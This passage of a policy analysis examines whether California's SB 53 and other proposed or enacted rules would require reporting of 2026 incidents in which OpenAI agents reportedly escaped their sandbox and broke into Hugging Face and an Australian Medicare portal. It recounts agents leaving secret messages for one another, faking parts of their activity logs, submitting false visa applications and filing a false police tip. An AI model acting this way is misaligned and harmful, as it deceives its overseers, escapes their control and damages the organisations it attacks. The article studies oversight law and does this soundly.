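4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

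A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

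The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both periods start at discovery, so neither limits how long an incident can go unnoticed.

### What the state receives

The report has four parts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The Act does not require the model version, the logs or an analysis of the cause. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. American carmakers, by contrast, must correct their crash reports when they learn that important facts in them were wrong.

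The Cal OES page on SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal where developers and the public can submit reports. Cal OES, California's emergency office, must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could mention near misses that are not reportable as incidents, but each developer decides how to assess the risk.

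Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary with anonymised and aggregated information.

The office has not said on its page how many reports it has received. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local. She added that no developer had met the law's thresholds when the state passed it. If the first annual summary contains no incidents, readers will not know whether none occurred or developers failed to report them.

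SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about certain dangers. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

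This protection partly addresses the problem of engineers who report on their employer's product. But it covers only disclosures that the employee reasonably believes reveal a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who wanted to report a less serious break-in might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

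*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the four categories to the attack soon after it became public. The table summarises the result.

| Category | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, with death or injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No known harm close to the thresholds |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | The agents escaped, but no known injury |
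| Deception of the developer | Uncertain |

The fourth category depends on three disputed points. One is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena noted in July that the agents might have just used every available means to complete their task, and that nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August report makes deception much easier to argue. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs.

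KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53's exception for evaluations expressly covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them. It covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure how well the models could hack, and did not expect them to attack a real company.

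The hardest condition to meet is that the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents arguably did both. But the definition also requires a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one AI platform is weak evidence of how much that risk has grown.

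Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings 16 days later. The office has since told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not include the emergency office. Outsiders cannot easily check because SB 53 reports are exempt from the public records law.

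If the attack had been reportable, the report would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI publicly announced its role on 21 July, so the law would not have produced a faster first notice. It might have produced a less selective one if the state could have asked further questions. OpenAI limited the outside investigation by METR and Redwood to 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and repaired the failure. SB 53's short form does not cover these matters either.

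Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a developer decide whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen before knowing whether it has to report. Officials often need the report, and the investigation that follows it, to answer those questions.

### Proposals to widen the definition

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. With a shared definition, developers don't have to apply a different test in each state, which partly answers the complaint that state laws create a patchwork. But an attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same doubts in all three states.

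OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had opposed the law. Whatever its other motives, OpenAI's change of position makes commercial sense because it had already suffered bad publicity for its own incident, and a wider reporting duty would make its competitors disclose theirs.

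Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on how much an incident could teach the government or the public. A developer would report unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but the duty would no longer depend on either. They would also pay more attention to models that developers use internally, since these may be more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify under their proposal.

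The word "unexpected" would need a limit, because researchers test models partly to find behaviour they did not expect. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the rules as officials learn which events matter. The agency could, for example, stop requiring reports of a type of failure once developers had understood and dealt with it.

California's emergency office has no such power. Governor Gavin Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and from January 2027 the state's technology department must recommend changes to some definitions every year. But those definitions concern which models and developers the law covers, not what counts as a "critical safety incident". Widening the definition of that term would require new legislation. Newsom signed two bills on AI safeguards in the autumn, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas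 OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, but it is unclear whether either changed what developers must report.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is not a neutral judge, since he is defending his own bill while running for Congress. But SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits of leading developers' safety practices, which would at least have given someone outside the company a chance to find an incident that the company had missed. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 after eight Californian members of Congress called its concerns hypothetical, an objection that looks weaker after the events of 2026. Newsom gave a different reason, that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

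### What California learned from its investigation

California obtained more information by investigating OpenAI than it is known to have received through SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September and later issued a subpoena that also covered other incidents. He sued the company on 16 November.

In the complaint, California says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking about safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab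 had identified.

The figure of 80 is a poor guide to how often OpenAI's agents escape. Eighty losses of control in 100,000 test runs would be 1,000 times the rate of 80 in 100 million, and the state may define a loss of control differently from the company. Still, if none of the 80 events involved an injury, catastrophic harm or the kind of deception SB 53 describes, OpenAI could have complied fully with the law's reporting duty without telling the state about any of them.

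The lawsuit relies on other laws. California claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about their safety. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state is seeking civil penalties and changes to the company's business practices. Neither Lecher nor NPR mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to report an incident under SB 53.

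### A federal demand without a penalty

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill in Congress, would give developers seven days to report incidents. It does not appear to have become law. In mid-October the White House was still considering whether developers should have to report incidents at all.

President Trump set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the task force said that notifying affected parties and repairing the harm was "not optional" and a critical national security duty. It told every AI developer to report security breaches immediately, said it would not tolerate delays, and said it expected developers to cooperate with law enforcement. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* points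 out that the statement specified no penalties.

The October statement appears to be a government demand that created no legal duty. Eight days later Jay Clayton, the head of the task force and director of national intelligence, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He would have had little reason to consider a mandate if the statement had already created one. The task force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations.

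Developers may comply anyway. Clayton said he had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent a repetition, and a company would be reluctant to refuse the director of national intelligence. But officials can apply this kind of pressure only if they know about an incident, and an agency may not know that an AI agent submitted a form.

The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary, so it does not fill the gap. California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, but according to KQED, no similar public disclosure rule covers AI developers whose models escape. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim may therefore have to inform the public even though the developer of the attacking agent has no such duty.

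A future federal system could replace some state reporting. SB 53 lets California's emergency office recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, and failing to meet it would violate California law, so even federal guidance without a penalty could become enforceable in California. The October statement is probably too vague to qualify, since it doesn't define an incident or set a deadline in days.

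The federal and state governments could also cooperate less. According to CBS News, Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Representative Ro Khanna, who criticized SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still did not regret opposing it and preferred federal regulation. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, developers would have fewer obligations than they have now.

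### Australia agrees to consider a mandate

Australia commissioned a rapid review in September, after OpenAI told the government that an agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

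The third recommendation, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reports would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents, among other things. By accepting it, the government promised to consider a reporting duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no duty and set no start date.

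CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* would have given many readers a different impression. It reported that Australia would require companies to report immediately when their models "go rogue". The confusion began at least partly with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". His words may show what the government intends to do, but that intention places no legal duty on companies.

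The government will consider five other obligations alongside prompt notice of incidents, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Companies would have to:

- maintain safety controls throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent assessments of their models
- publish their safety frameworks
- respond when standards and rules change

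Officials will also examine penalties for gross breaches of the rules and a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. A developer might commit the offence if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model caused. Albanese said Australia would establish an AI safety regulator. On 20 November, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still described both the regulator and the reporting duties as plans.

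UA.News, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI learned of the June breach in August and told the government in mid-September. OpenAI therefore took between 32 and 91 days to discover the breach, and roughly another 15 to 45 to report it. With a deadline of seven days after discovery, the government would have known by 7 September at the latest, but OpenAI would not have discovered the breach any sooner.

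In its early advice in October, a separate parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua. This could reduce a developer's control over what the government is told, because the experts would not have to wait for the company to decide that an event was reportable. They would still depend on the company's monitoring and could not report a breach recorded in a transcript that nobody had read.

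Australia's draft wording risks being too broad, whereas California's is too narrow. "Misaligned behaviour" would cover the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches without requiring an injury, but without a threshold it could also cover trivial errors. Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million tasks a month and depart from their instructions in 0.1% of them. If every departure were reportable, that developer alone would send the regulator 10,000 reports a month.

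### Lawsuits, paperwork and secrets

Critics of mandatory reporting argue that companies will face lawsuits over what they disclose. The California case gives this objection some support. NPR notes that the state drew on OpenAI's disclosures in its complaint, so a lawyer at another developer could reasonably advise the company to publish less. Mandatory reports could carry a similar risk. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests but does not bar their use in court. The attorney general can pass the reports on and sue for penalties.

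Staying silent would not have fully protected OpenAI, though. Hugging Face had detected the attack before OpenAI did, and Bonta could subpoena information about other incidents. He is also suing over the testing and over statements that allegedly misled the public. A fuller initial account might have weakened the claim about misleading statements, even if it strengthened the claim about unsafe tests.

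Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing companies to anonymise and combine some reports, so that the law does not punish those that look for problems. This would help the government follow trends, but there are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name does little to hide its identity. A limited-use rule like the FAA's would protect a company even when officials could identify it, because they could not use its own report to punish it.

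One objection to reporting duties is that officials will receive many reports they cannot use. This objection is strong against a rule that covers all misaligned behaviour, but much weaker against SB 53, which has a short form and a very high threshold. Arnold and Llerena argue that such a high threshold defeats the purpose, since the government would hear about mass deaths or $1 billion in damage without a report. They may be overstating this a little, because people could know about a disaster but learn only from a report that an AI model had contributed to it.

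A modest expansion of reporting duties would probably cost a large developer little. NHTSA estimates that an automated vehicle crash report costs a company about $253. If an AI incident cost 100 times as much to document, 80 reports would cost about $2 million, or 0.4% of the revenue at which California considers a developer large. This estimate excludes the cost of finding the incidents and of any resulting lawsuits.

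Arnold and Llerena would reduce the work further by letting developers report less urgent incidents periodically. In an emergency, the developer would send a brief notice while dealing with the problem and a full account afterwards. They also warn against tying the duty to report to a company's own risk assessments unless the law sets minimum standards for them. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting by assessing its models less carefully.

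The remaining objection is that reports could leak trade secrets or teach attackers how to repeat an incident. California's legislature accepted this argument when it exempted the reports from the public records law. It also told the emergency office to leave sensitive information out of the annual summary and to show reports on internal use only to staff who need them.

Arnold and Llerena agree that companies need confidentiality but think some state laws restrict sharing too much. A state agency may lack the expertise to judge a report about a dangerous model, while federal officials who have that expertise might never see it. They point out that outside specialists, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, quickly raised useful questions about the Hugging Face attack because they could discuss it in public. An agency could publish the type of failure and how it was fixed while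 withholding instructions for an attack.

California's anonymised summary may contain less than that. If the office reviews only two incidents in a year, both at well-known companies, it may have to remove nearly every technical detail to avoid identifying the companies. A hospital choosing an AI agent would then learn that two critical safety incidents had occurred, but not whether either involved the product it was considering.
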